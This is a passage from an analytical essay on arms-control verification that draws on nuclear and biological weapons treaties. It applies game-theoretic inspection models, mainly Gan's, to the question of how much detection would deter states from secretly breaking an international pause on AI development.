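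The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went much further, banning nuclear explosions of any size. No monitoring system can rule out extremely small ones, which is why *Seismic verification of underground explosions* treats a verifiable complete ban as a contradiction in terms. Shortly before the US Senate voted in October 1999, the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The agency could not tell whether two events at Russia's Arctic test site in September were nuclear explosions. Federation of American Scientists (2000) counts the Post's article among the most damaging to the treaty.

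Spring (1999) argued in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that the CIA's uncertainty proved the ban unverifiable. Spring also feared that an elaborate monitoring system would create false confidence, because people would take a lack of evidence of cheating as evidence that there was none. In testimony quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the physicist Sidney Drell told senators that the United States could verify the treaty effectively. The two could accept the same seismic evidence and still reach opposite conclusions, because Drell was talking about tests that could undercut American security, while Spring was concerned with tests of any size.

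The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Verification was only part of the case against it. Spring also argued that the United States needed to test its own weapons to keep them reliable, which perfect monitoring would not have changed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, many senators who seemed undecided had made up their minds before the hearings, and only one witness testified specifically about verification, in a closed session.

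A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences later gave the treaty's supporters stronger evidence. It concluded in 2002 that nobody could confidently hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, even by trying to muffle it. A second Academy report, in 2012, found that anyone testing in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep even a fully muffled explosion below 1 kiloton to limit the chance of detection to 10 percent. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

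### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it lost little by signing. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the wider programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, after the violation had continued for nearly two decades.

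The Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical example for people who distrust unverified promises. Spring notes that Iraq also built biological weapons despite the convention. It is harder to say how much inspections would have helped. Daley explains that missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Spring writes that years of UN inspections after the Gulf War failed to account fully for Iraq's biological programme.

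Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention but failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. AI presents similar difficulties, though large data centres are much easier to find than fermenters.

### Political choices and real violations

Krass distinguishes three American attitudes to verification. The "substantive" school, which included Brown, cared about violations that could change the military balance. The "legalistic" school thought small violations mattered too, because they showed whether a country could be trusted and might be a test of how firmly others would react. The "metaphysical" school expected the Soviets to cheat and wanted proof that they had not, which no amount of evidence can provide. Krass favours the substantive approach. Stricter standards require more sensitive monitoring, which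 produces more false alarms.

The standard people chose also depended on what they thought nuclear weapons were for. Those who believed that a secure ability to retaliate was enough to deter an attack could tolerate fairly large violations, while those who thought that even a small advantage gave a country political power could tolerate very little. Better seismometers or satellites would not have settled this disagreement.

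Some officials also used verification as an excuse. The preface to Krass's book warns that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. In the first SALT negotiations, President Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspections if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept. Soviet diplomats used proposals for complete disarmament in a similar way. Krass accepts that most negotiations also involved genuine concerns about verification. One way to tell genuine concerns from excuses is to ask critics what monitoring would change their minds. If they would still oppose the agreement with perfect monitoring, as Spring apparently would have opposed the test ban, verification is not their main objection.

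Critics could still point to serious violations. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Dewey writes that American intelligence took about 18 months to notice it because nobody was looking there. Dewey also cites the SS-25, a long-range missile that the Reagan administration said broke the SALT II agreement. In the critics' view, the risk of detection had not deterred Moscow, the violations were militarily significant, and Moscow faced almost no penalty after Washington found them. Kenneth Adelman, Rostow's successor, argued in Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* that anyone serious about arms control had to be serious about compliance.

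Smith answered the administration's accusations by saying that the alleged violations had no substantial military significance. The Krasnoyarsk case partly supports both sides. The radar was an enormous building, and American intelligence found it years before it could have worked, as Brown's double bind would predict. But the Soviet government had still tried to build it, and did not admit the violation until 1989. This is evidence against assuming that a state will always find cheating irrational when the other side is likely to detect it.

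In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010), formerly the US official responsible for verification, accepts that verification can never be perfect. DeSutter argues that how good it needs to be depends on the other country's record, the danger of a violation and how difficult it would be to deny the violator any benefit. DeSutter expected few violations of New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, partly because its terms left Russia little reason to cheat. A good compliance record can therefore come from a weak treaty as well as from strong verification. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the United States kept to the limits anyway until the treaty expired in February 2026.

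American voters seem to have been less demanding than many of these critics. In a poll after the 1980 election, 90 percent favoured continued arms control talks with the Soviet Union. About half of them thought the Soviets would probably not keep their side of a bargain.

### What applies to AI?

Nitze's standard is a useful starting point for AI because it replaces the impossible demand to find every violation with three questions governments can discuss: how large a covert project would need to be to matter, how long it would take to produce an advantage, and how quickly they could respond. The answers may be much less reassuring for AI than they were for missiles.

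Secretly adding 1 percent to a huge nuclear arsenal changes little. But 1 percent of the world's AI chips, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours if they could all work together at the speed assumed earlier. A project that small could matter if everyone else had stopped training large models. Brown's double bind works only if significant violations have to be large, which may not be true of AI.

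Rivals would also have fewer chances to detect a secret AI program than a secret missile program. A new missile went through four visible stages over a decade, while a state that already had hidden chips might need only two steps, training a model and using it. If rivals had a 50 percent chance of noticing each step, the state would escape detection 25 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the missile. The state could also test the model indoors, while a missile test is visible from space. Hidden missiles become less reliable without tests. A model's weights do not wear out, though the chips that run it do.

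There might still be enough time to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, a follower needs 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the leader discovers the work after 4 months and needs 6 to restart its own programme, it will have restarted 2 months before the follower catches up. But if a single training run of a few weeks could produce a decisive advantage, inspectors would have to find the chips before the run began.

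Nuclear powers could also tolerate some cheating because each expected to be able to retaliate no matter what the other had hidden. Daley warns that a race for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may not offer that reassurance. Governments that expect any lead in AI to shrink over time can reasonably adopt the standards of the 1970s and 1980s, while those that expect a lead to become permanent will want a standard closer to Truman's.

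Past experience in writing limits that inspectors can check applies more readily to AI. Nitze thought a treaty that allowed some long-range missiles would need more inspections than the INF Treaty, which banned all missiles of the types it covered. Under a complete ban, a single missile proves a violation. A ban on unregistered clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents has the same advantage, because inspectors who find one do not have to work out what it was computing. The ban does not help inspectors with registered chips, which owners may use for some purposes but not others.

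Scientists can also test ways to monitor an AI agreement before governments are ready to sign one. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI researchers would have to work in much shorter cycles and revise their methods as the technology changed, because better algorithms keep weakening any fixed compute limit.

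## How high must the chance of detection be to deter cheating?

Nitze wanted the United States to detect a serious violation in time to respond, but he did not say how likely detection had to be. Inspectors can discourage cheating without catching every cheater. A train company can deter fare dodging by checking only some passengers if the fine is much larger than the fare. A government considering breaking an AI agreement faces the same kind of choice as a passenger considering whether to buy a ticket, although the stakes are far higher and much harder to measure.

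### The deterrence threshold

Let C be the value to a state of mutual restraint, and T the value of cheating undetected while its rival complies. Let R be the value of the race that begins if the rival discovers the cheating and resumes its own programme. If the detection probability is p, a state that cheats can expect

pR + (1 − p)T.

Cheating does not pay as long as this is no greater than C, which is the same as saying that

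p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the lowest detection probability at which a state no longer expects to gain by cheating. T − C is what a state gains by cheating undetected instead of complying. T − R is what it loses if the cheating is detected. The formula applies only in a prisoners' dilemma, where T is greater than C and C is greater than R.

In Gan's prisoners' dilemma, the payoff is 2.5 for complying (C), 3.2 for cheating undetected (T) and 1.0 for cheating and being caught (R). The threshold is therefore 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. At that detection probability, a cheater can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as it would get by complying, and at any higher probability complying is better.

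With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the threshold is low because a state that cheats has more to lose than to gain. It gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so it needs to succeed more than two times in three for cheating to be worthwhile. Inspectors could therefore miss most covert projects, and a state would still expect to lose by starting one.

### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

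At the 32 percent threshold, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government may find that alarming even if it accepts the calculation, because it doesn't know its rival's payoffs, and the rival's leaders might be reckless or underestimate the inspectors. So it may also set a tolerated breakout risk, the highest chance it will accept that an attempted breakout succeeds undetected. A government that tolerates a 5 percent risk needs a detection probability of 95 percent, whatever the deterrence threshold is.

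The two standards require very different chances of detection. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival will attempt a breakout, regardless of the chance of detection. With 32 percent detection, the chance of a successful secret breakout is 0.05 × 0.68, or 3.4 percent. With 95 percent detection, it is 0.25 percent.

Whether 3.4 percent is acceptable depends on how badly a successful breakout would hurt the victim. In Gan's payoffs, a state that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out gets 0.6, not much less than the 1.0 it would get from an open race, so it has little reason to insist on 95 percent detection. If a government instead values that outcome at −100, because it expects permanent domination, then, leaving aside the cost of monitoring, it should sign at 32 percent detection only if it puts the chance of its rival cheating below about 2 percent. At 95 percent detection, it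 could sign with a chance of cheating as high as 23 percent.

Monitoring also costs money, and in Gan's model neither country will pay more for it than the agreement is worth to that country, which is C − R, or 1.5. At the price Gan assumes, and with 12 months to discover a covert project, a country that spends 1.5 gets a detection probability of at most about 49 percent. To reach 95 percent, each country would have to pay 6.7, more than four times what it gains from the agreement. A government that demanded 95 percent would therefore refuse a deal that, on these numbers, deters cheating. The price of monitoring would have to fall by more than three quarters before both countries would accept an agreement that required 95 percent.

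### What moves the threshold?

Gan builds the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future that advanced AI brings is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if both hold back or both race, while a successful cheater gets all of it. The chance of an AI catastrophe, which destroys everything of value, is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives

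C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

The next table uses different inputs but keeps the other assumptions the same. All of its rows are worked examples, not estimates.

| Worked example | Mutual restraint | Undetected cheating | Detected cheating | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's inputs | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Control is worth 20 instead of 4 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 5.8 | 62% |
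| A detected cheater pays a further penalty of 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 22% |
| A lone cheater runs a 40% risk of catastrophe | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | None needed |
| Control is worth 20 and a lone cheater runs a 40% risk | 9.7 | 11.8 | 5.8 | 35% |
| A detected cheater keeps three quarters of control | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 44% |

Deterring a state that cares much more about control takes a much higher chance of detection, but in this model the threshold stays below 70 percent however much the state values control. This is because a cheater whose rival restarts in time gives up half of the control and doubles its risk of catastrophe. A demand for 95 percent therefore has to be based on the fear that the rival will cheat against its own interest, or that a restart will come too late to restore an even race, rather than on the worry that the rival might value control very highly.

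A modest mistake about how much a rival values control can still matter. Suppose Washington assumed that Beijing valued control at 4 and accepted a 32 percent chance of detection, while Beijing actually valued it at 20. Beijing would then expect to gain from cheating, and it would probably go undetected. If the two countries instead bought all the monitoring they were willing to pay for, the resulting 49 percent chance of detection would deter a rival that valued control at up to about 7.5. Buying more than the minimum therefore gives some protection against misjudging the other side.

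The penalty lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, because a cheater who is caught loses more. It could be a trade embargo or the loss of access to foreign chips. The example assumes that the other country will impose the penalty and lose nothing by doing so.

The 40 percent risk removes the temptation, because cheating alone would then be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8, or 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from restraint. The prisoners' dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk passes 34 percent. But a state that values control at 20 would still be tempted at 40 percent.

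A second, differently built model also has a point at which the temptation disappears. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let each of two countries either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A country that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 0 in the harshest version, and loss of control lowers both countries' payoffs by an amount that Roussel and colleagues vary.

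Suppose the countries are equally capable and the more capable side nearly always wins. A country that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, racing stops being worthwhile once loss of control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Doubling the model's uncertainty about the outcome of a race lowers this threshold to about 0.8, because racing then improves a country's chances less.

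A country whose rival is already racing needs a much stronger reason to pause. In the first of these examples, loss of control would have to cost nearly nine times as much as a safe victory is worth. If it costs between 1.6 and 9 times as much, the two countries are in an assurance game, and inspections would mainly reassure them. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes since 2023. These are weak evidence of what the two governments believe, and a government can believe that AI is dangerous without knowing whether the cost is 1 or 9 on this scale.

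### Monitoring, time and the threat to restart

The threshold formula uses a single detection probability. In Gan's model, that probability depends on how intensively inspectors look and how long they have. Its main example is a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind.

Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings it would produce per month if a covert project existed. If the rate is m and inspectors have w months, the chance that they find the project in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Doubling the rate and halving the time leaves this chance unchanged. At the start of the pause inspectors have 12 months, so a rate of 0.032 findings per month is enough for a 32 percent chance of detection. Such very light monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a covert project.

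The response window is the time inspectors have. For a covert project in the follower country, Gan sets it equal to the time the follower needs to catch up with the stationary leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. Catching up takes 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag, because the follower slows down as it gets closer. At first it makes 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader's work, but later there is less left to learn and it has to rely on its own slower research.

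After a finding, the leader has to decide whether to restart its own programme. The threat to restart deters cheating only if the leader would carry it out. In the main example it would, because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. Compared with waiting, restarting gives the leader back its half of control, which is worth 1.2 after weighting by the chance of surviving the race. The leader loses 0.6 of that to higher costs and another 0.2 to the greater chance of catastrophe.

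This calculation can fail if governments believe a race is very dangerous, even though that belief also gives them a reason to sign. If both sides thought a race carried more than about a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, with the other inputs unchanged, the leader would rather wait than restart. The follower would know that the threat to restart was empty, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

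Gan finds the same problem after replacing the example's risks with the higher ones from a simulation of AI development. A race that begins at the start of the pause then ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, so the leader's threat is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The two countries can then sustain the agreement until month 10.4. It is unclear how they would sustain it for the first six months.

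If the simulation assumes that a race carries a much lower risk, 28 percent, the threat to resume it is credible from the beginning. But the agreement is worth less to both countries, and they can pay for enough monitoring only at the very start. Halving the price of monitoring would let them pay for enough until month 5.3. An agreement is easiest to sustain when a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not so dangerous that nobody would resume it.

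### Why does cooperation end at month 18.9?

During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so the speed at which a country could advance doubles only every 12 months. A covert project that starts later in the pause has more chips, so it covers the same distance faster. The leader appears to be as far ahead as before, but it has less time to respond.

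| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Deterrence requires a 32 percent chance of detection throughout, but inspectors have less and less time to reach it, so they must monitor more intensively. At Gan's price of 27 per unit of monitoring, a country that gains 1.5 from cooperating will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings per month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to reach 32 percent. The response window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, even at month 24, but the monitoring required would make the agreement worth less than the race, which is worth 1.0. Both countries would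 then rather give up the agreement.

How long the agreement would last depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, when the scheduled end would be so close that a covert project could no longer catch up before the leader restarted anyway. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain an agreement at all. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if either the leader needed two months to restart or compute doubled every three months instead of six.

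If the value of control rises to 20, deterrence requires a 62 percent chance of detection, but the date changes less than this higher threshold suggests. Each country also gains 3.9 from cooperating and will pay more for monitoring. In this worked example, which assumes that the price of monitoring stays at 27, the shortest workable window is about 6.7 months, almost the same as before.

In this model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped countries from adding chips would largely avoid the problem. The AI Futures Project's plan lets data centres keep growing and includes a five-year pause. On Gan's main figures, such a pause would run into trouble in its second year unless monitoring became cheaper or the agreement became more valuable. Negotiators could plan for this by requiring faster detection as the pause goes on or by scheduling an earlier restart.

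### Rivals of similar strength

In the main example, the leader has a comfortable amount of time because the follower depends heavily on copying. A follower with more compute of its own would catch up sooner. If copying supplied 41 percent of its early progress instead of 81 percent, it would need 7.6 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and the agreement would last only until month 2.5. With as much compute as the leader and no need to copy, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two countries would pay for. If monitoring were half the price, though, they could sustain an agreement for a while.

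When neither country is ahead, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater in front. If any lead is enough to win, the other country then has no time to respond. Gan therefore asks how long a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause.

| Lead needed for a decisive advantage | Last month in which equal rivals can sustain the agreement |
|---|---|
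| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

The disagreement about whether AI leads last affects both how much a victim of cheating would lose and how long inspectors have to detect it. If a six-month lead is decisive, equal rivals cannot reach a workable agreement at Gan's price for monitoring. If it takes an 18-month lead, inspectors have nearly two years.

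The countries' prospects in an open race matter too. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of control instead of half, the follower would expect less from both cooperation and a race but would gain just as much from a successful breakout. The follower would therefore be more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. The agreement would last only until month 10.8, or month 2.9 if the leader expected 60 percent. A treaty that gave the follower a larger share would last longer, and Gan estimates that one giving it 55 percent could last until month 25.7.

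These results matter for the United States and China because analysts disagree about the size of the gap between them and about how much Chinese progress comes from copying. A leader might try to lengthen the window by protecting its research, since a follower that learns less from abroad takes longer to catch up. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which ideas spread raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity raises it only to 13.3.

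### Making the agreement worth more

Negotiators could also make cheating less tempting by making compliance more beneficial. Gan considers a term requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader during the pause, with inspectors verifying this. In the simulation of a full 36-month pause, this term lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about 32 percent before rounding.

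Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk assumed for mutual restraint in the game, lowering it to 6.8 percent. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country has slightly less to gain by cheating and is willing to pay slightly more for monitoring, so the deterrence threshold falls from 32 to about 27 percent and the shortest workable window from 6.89 to 5.44 months. The agreement lasts until month 25.5, more than six months longer than without the safety research.

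Checking the research would also add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than before if that cost rose by less than 27 percent. The calculation shows how sensitive the date is to small changes in the value of cooperation, but the extra six months are only illustrative because they combine a simulated result with an assumed risk.

The benefit also depends on whether inspectors can recognise safety research. A method for making AI more reliable might, like forbidden research, also make it more capable. Gan assumes that safety research does not speed up a covert project. If it did, the response window would be shorter, which could offset some of the gain.

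### What the model leaves out

Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so no false alarm sets off a race and nobody disputes the evidence. Gan also assumes that any finding within the response window restores an even race, no matter how close the cheater was to catching up. In practice, a cheater would probably be better off if its covert project were found in the eleventh month than in the first. If the cheater kept three quarters of control after detection instead of half, the threshold would be 44 percent, as in the earlier table.

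The model's cost of monitoring includes resources such as staff and equipment, but not the secrets that inspectors might expose. At the start of the pause, the agreement is worth 1.64 to each country after monitoring costs, and a race is worth 1.0. If either country valued the secrets it would expose at more than 0.64, it would refuse to sign, even though the monitoring would deter cheating. Since both governments treat their most advanced AI as a matter of national security, the loss of secrets could easily outweigh the costs that the model includes.

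Some of Gan's simplifications make the agreement look more durable than it might be. Gan counts any catastrophe as if it happened at the end of the period and gives future gains the same weight as present ones. A more realistic cheater would care less about a late penalty, so the chance of detection would have to be higher. Gan also fixes the response window for cheating by the leader at 12 months. If the leader's growing compute shortened that window too, and a 12-month lead was decisive, the agreement would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

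Other omissions have the opposite effect. The game covers one round of decisions, but governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it. Monitoring may also become cheaper as inspectors gain experience.

Even if every condition holds, mutual cheating is still possible. An agreement can work when the chance of detection reaches the threshold, but only if governments also expect each other to comply.

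### Older inspection games

Researchers have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s using mathematical models called inspection games. In these models, an inspector with limited resources tries to prevent another player from breaking a rule, and that player breaks it only if doing so seems worthwhile. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the field from early work on a nuclear test ban, through safeguards on nuclear material, to the INF Treaty and the ban on chemical weapons. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) sets out the statistics and game theory for inspectors to use.

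In the simplest arms control game, a state's payoff is 0 for complying, d for undetected cheating and −b for detected cheating. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that the state complies if the chance of missing a violation is below 1/(1 + d/b). In Gan's example, d is 0.7 and b is 1.5, so inspectors can miss up to 68 percent of violations, which is equivalent to the 32 percent detection threshold. Gan adds to this by tying the threshold to a shrinking response window and to a limit on what the countries will pay.

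Inspection theorists distinguish between technical inputs, such as how often a sensor misses a violation, and political ones, such as how much a state wants to cheat. According to the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), inspectors can often plan the best schedule for catching a cheater from technical inputs alone, but they also need political inputs to work out whether that schedule will deter a state from cheating. Engineers could measure how often satellites miss a hidden data centre, but they have no comparable way to measure how much Beijing or Washington values control over advanced AI.

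*Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) calls nuclear safeguards effective if they make compliance the state's best choice, and efficient if they do so at the lowest cost. The monitoring in Gan's table meets both definitions because it is the minimum needed to deter cheating. A government worried about the breakout risk that this monitoring still allows would call it inadequate.

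The older games also model whether inspectors will keep inspecting, which Gan mostly takes for granted. If inspectors are confident that a state is complying, they may decide that inspections are not worth the trouble, especially if these sometimes produce false alarms. The state may then start to cheat. In one of Avenhaus's models, a state in this position cheats some of the time, but it complies if the inspectors commit publicly and credibly to a suitable plan. Gan's countries make a similar commitment by paying for monitoring in advance.

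A commitment of this kind need not mean constant inspection. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that countries will use verification technology less often as it improves. A simple example suggests why. If a method catches 40 percent of cheaters when inspectors use it, they have to use it 80 percent of the time to reach a 32 percent chance of detection. If it catches 80 percent, they need to use it only 40 percent of the time for the same chance. More accurate equipment could therefore let inspectors enter data centres less often.

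Surprise inspections can also deter cheating with a smaller penalty. Suppose inspectors visit once during the year and once at the end, and each visit is certain to detect any earlier violation. A cheater's gain grows with every month it goes undetected. If the state can see when the first visit takes place, the best date for inspectors is the middle of the year, because the state can then cheat for at most six months before being caught, whether it starts in January or just after the visit. By Avenhaus's formulas, the state complies if the penalty is worth more than half the gain from a full year of cheating. If the inspectors choose the date at random and the state cannot observe the visit, a penalty worth about 37 percent of a year's gain is enough.

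Surprise helps less when visits are less reliable. If the extra visit finds only half of violations, the penalty has to be worth about 67 percent of a year's gain when the state can see the visit and 61 percent when it cannot. Remote checks on chips might come close to an unobservable inspection. The state would see a team arrive at a data centre, although the team could keep the date secret until then.

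Krieger and Avenhaus compare a known, fixed number of inspections with a plan that fixes only the average number, and find that the fixed number does not deter cheating. Once inspectors have used their last visit, the state knows it can cheat safely for the rest of the period. The seven annual inspections that the United States wanted for a test ban would have had this problem if inspectors had used them all by summer. If only the average is fixed, another visit is always possible, though inspectors may have to make more visits in some years.

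When an agreement covers several states, inspectors also have to divide their effort. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* treats this as a game with many players. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should look hardest where cheating is most profitable.

Some of these games also have a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) introduces a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose. Gan's response window is similar, but it shrinks as the pause continues. Suppose negotiators set a deadline of one year because the follower would need 12 months to catch up. A covert project that began a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who found it after ten months would have met the deadline, but the follower would already be ahead.

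## Is imperfect verification enough if cheating is costly and risky?

Gan's calculations count any covert project that stays hidden as a success. But a state could keep a project secret for years and still fail to build an AI that gave it an advantage. This possibility supports an argument that limits on AI can work even if inspectors miss many violations, which rests on three premises: a covert project must stay hidden until its AI is powerful enough to use, it must reach that point while the advantage still matters, and a state that tries and fails suffers serious consequences. If all three are true, most governments would do better to keep the agreement.

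A covert project's chance of success is the chance that it stays hidden multiplied by the chance that a hidden project finishes in time. Suppose rivals would find half of all covert projects, and each of the rest would have a 20 percent chance of finishing in time. Then 10 percent of covert projects would succeed. If every undetected project finished in time, rivals would have to find 90 percent of covert projects to keep the success rate at 10 percent.

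A state can speed up its project by adding chips and staff, but a larger project is easier to find. A small project takes longer, which gives rivals more years to find it. The table shows the chance that a project is still secret after a given time, assuming the same chance of discovery each year.

| Chance of discovery each year | Still secret after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
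| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

The table probably overstates the chance of discovering long projects, because some states hide things better than others. Suppose half of all projects face a 40 percent chance of discovery each year and the other half only 2 percent. After ten years, 41 percent of all projects would still be secret, nearly all of them from the well-hidden half. If every project instead faced the first-year average of 21 percent each year, only about 9 percent would still be secret.

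The third premise is about how much a state loses when cheating fails. Suppose that of every ten covert projects, rivals discover five, four stay hidden but finish too late, and one succeeds. If a state loses 30 units when it is discovered, loses 5 when it finishes too late, and gains 100 when it succeeds, it loses 7 per attempt on average. A state that valued success at 200 would gain 3 on average and might try.

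### The covert project in *Plan A*

The AI Futures Project has worked through this argument in more detail than anyone else. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes *Plan A* as an arms control deal that lets the United States and China take their time over safety without either worrying that the other will race ahead. To provide that assurance, the plan has to deal with chips that inspectors never find.

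In the scenario summarised in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, investigators account for the holdings of every company with more than about 2,800. They cannot trace about 1 percent of the chips sold, partly because smugglers kept no record of their customers. Half of the untraced chips turn up in data centres that satellites have found, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute.

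In the branch of the scenario that follows a covert project, China has about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are doing AI research. The covert project therefore has about 0.25 percent of the world's compute, and one chip for every 200 used in research. Its 500,000 chips are fewer than the forecasters' median estimate of 1.5 million for a competent Chinese effort, but that estimate did not allow for later detection.

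A covert project with a two-hundredth of the chips would work at more than a two-hundredth of the speed, because research has diminishing returns. In Gan's model, research goes twice as fast when compute quadruples, so a project with 500,000 chips would work about one fourteenth as fast as one with 100 million. The AI Futures Project expects an unrestrained race to take about a year to get from AI that automates coding to AI that could take control from humans. Its agreement begins about a year before AI automates coding. The covert project would thus have to make two years of full-speed progress, which would take it about 28 years.

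This rough calculation gives a result close to that of the AI Futures Project's more elaborate model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that a state hiding 1.5 percent of compute would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By the rule above, a state hiding 1.5 percent of 200 million chips, or 3 million, would need about 12 years.

Comparing a covert project with all the world's research chips may make the project look weaker than it is, since no single laboratory has all of them. If one laboratory with 20 million research chips could make the same progress in two years, a covert project with 500,000 would need about 13 years, rather than the 28 implied by the worldwide comparison.

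The covert effort also falls further behind as everyone else keeps building. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 120,000 for every chip in the covert effort. By then, dozens of companies are running AI close to the level of top human experts, so a secret AI would have to be far better than theirs to give its owner much power. For these reasons, Rodriguez and Cox report, the project thinks a covert effort with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones.

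The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a covert victory below 10 percent, partly because rivals might detect the project and partly because a hidden project would progress slowly. If rivals had an even chance of finding it, the estimate would hold as long as the hidden project had less than a 20 percent chance of finishing in time. If they had no chance of finding it, its chance of finishing in time would have to be below 10 percent. The estimate therefore relies heavily on forecasts of how fast AI research goes with few chips, which nobody has tested at this scale.

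### What secrecy costs

A covert project loses chips over time and has trouble replacing them. One participant in the discussion of the plan thinks most AI chips break after about five years of use, though nobody has a good estimate. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, a stock of 500,000 would fall to about 164,000 after five years and 54,000 after ten. The state could run the chips gently or keep some as spares, but the spares couldn't be used for research while in reserve. To buy more, it would have to get them out of factories where foreign inspectors count the output, and each purchase would add to the risk of discovery.

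The chips also need power. If they use as much as H100s, 500,000 of them draw about 500 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station, although newer chips would need much less for the same work. In the scenario, China builds its secret site under a hydroelectric dam, close to a large supply of electricity. But few places are suitable, and foreign intelligence agencies could list them.

Protecting the project's results adds further expense. Anyone with unrestricted access to a leading model's weights can easily copy them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that a secret American project would need purpose-built data centres modelled on the sealed rooms where defence agencies handle classified material, with thick concrete walls and sometimes underground. Researchers in such a building can't easily ask colleagues elsewhere for help, and they can't learn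 from millions of users as a commercial laboratory does.

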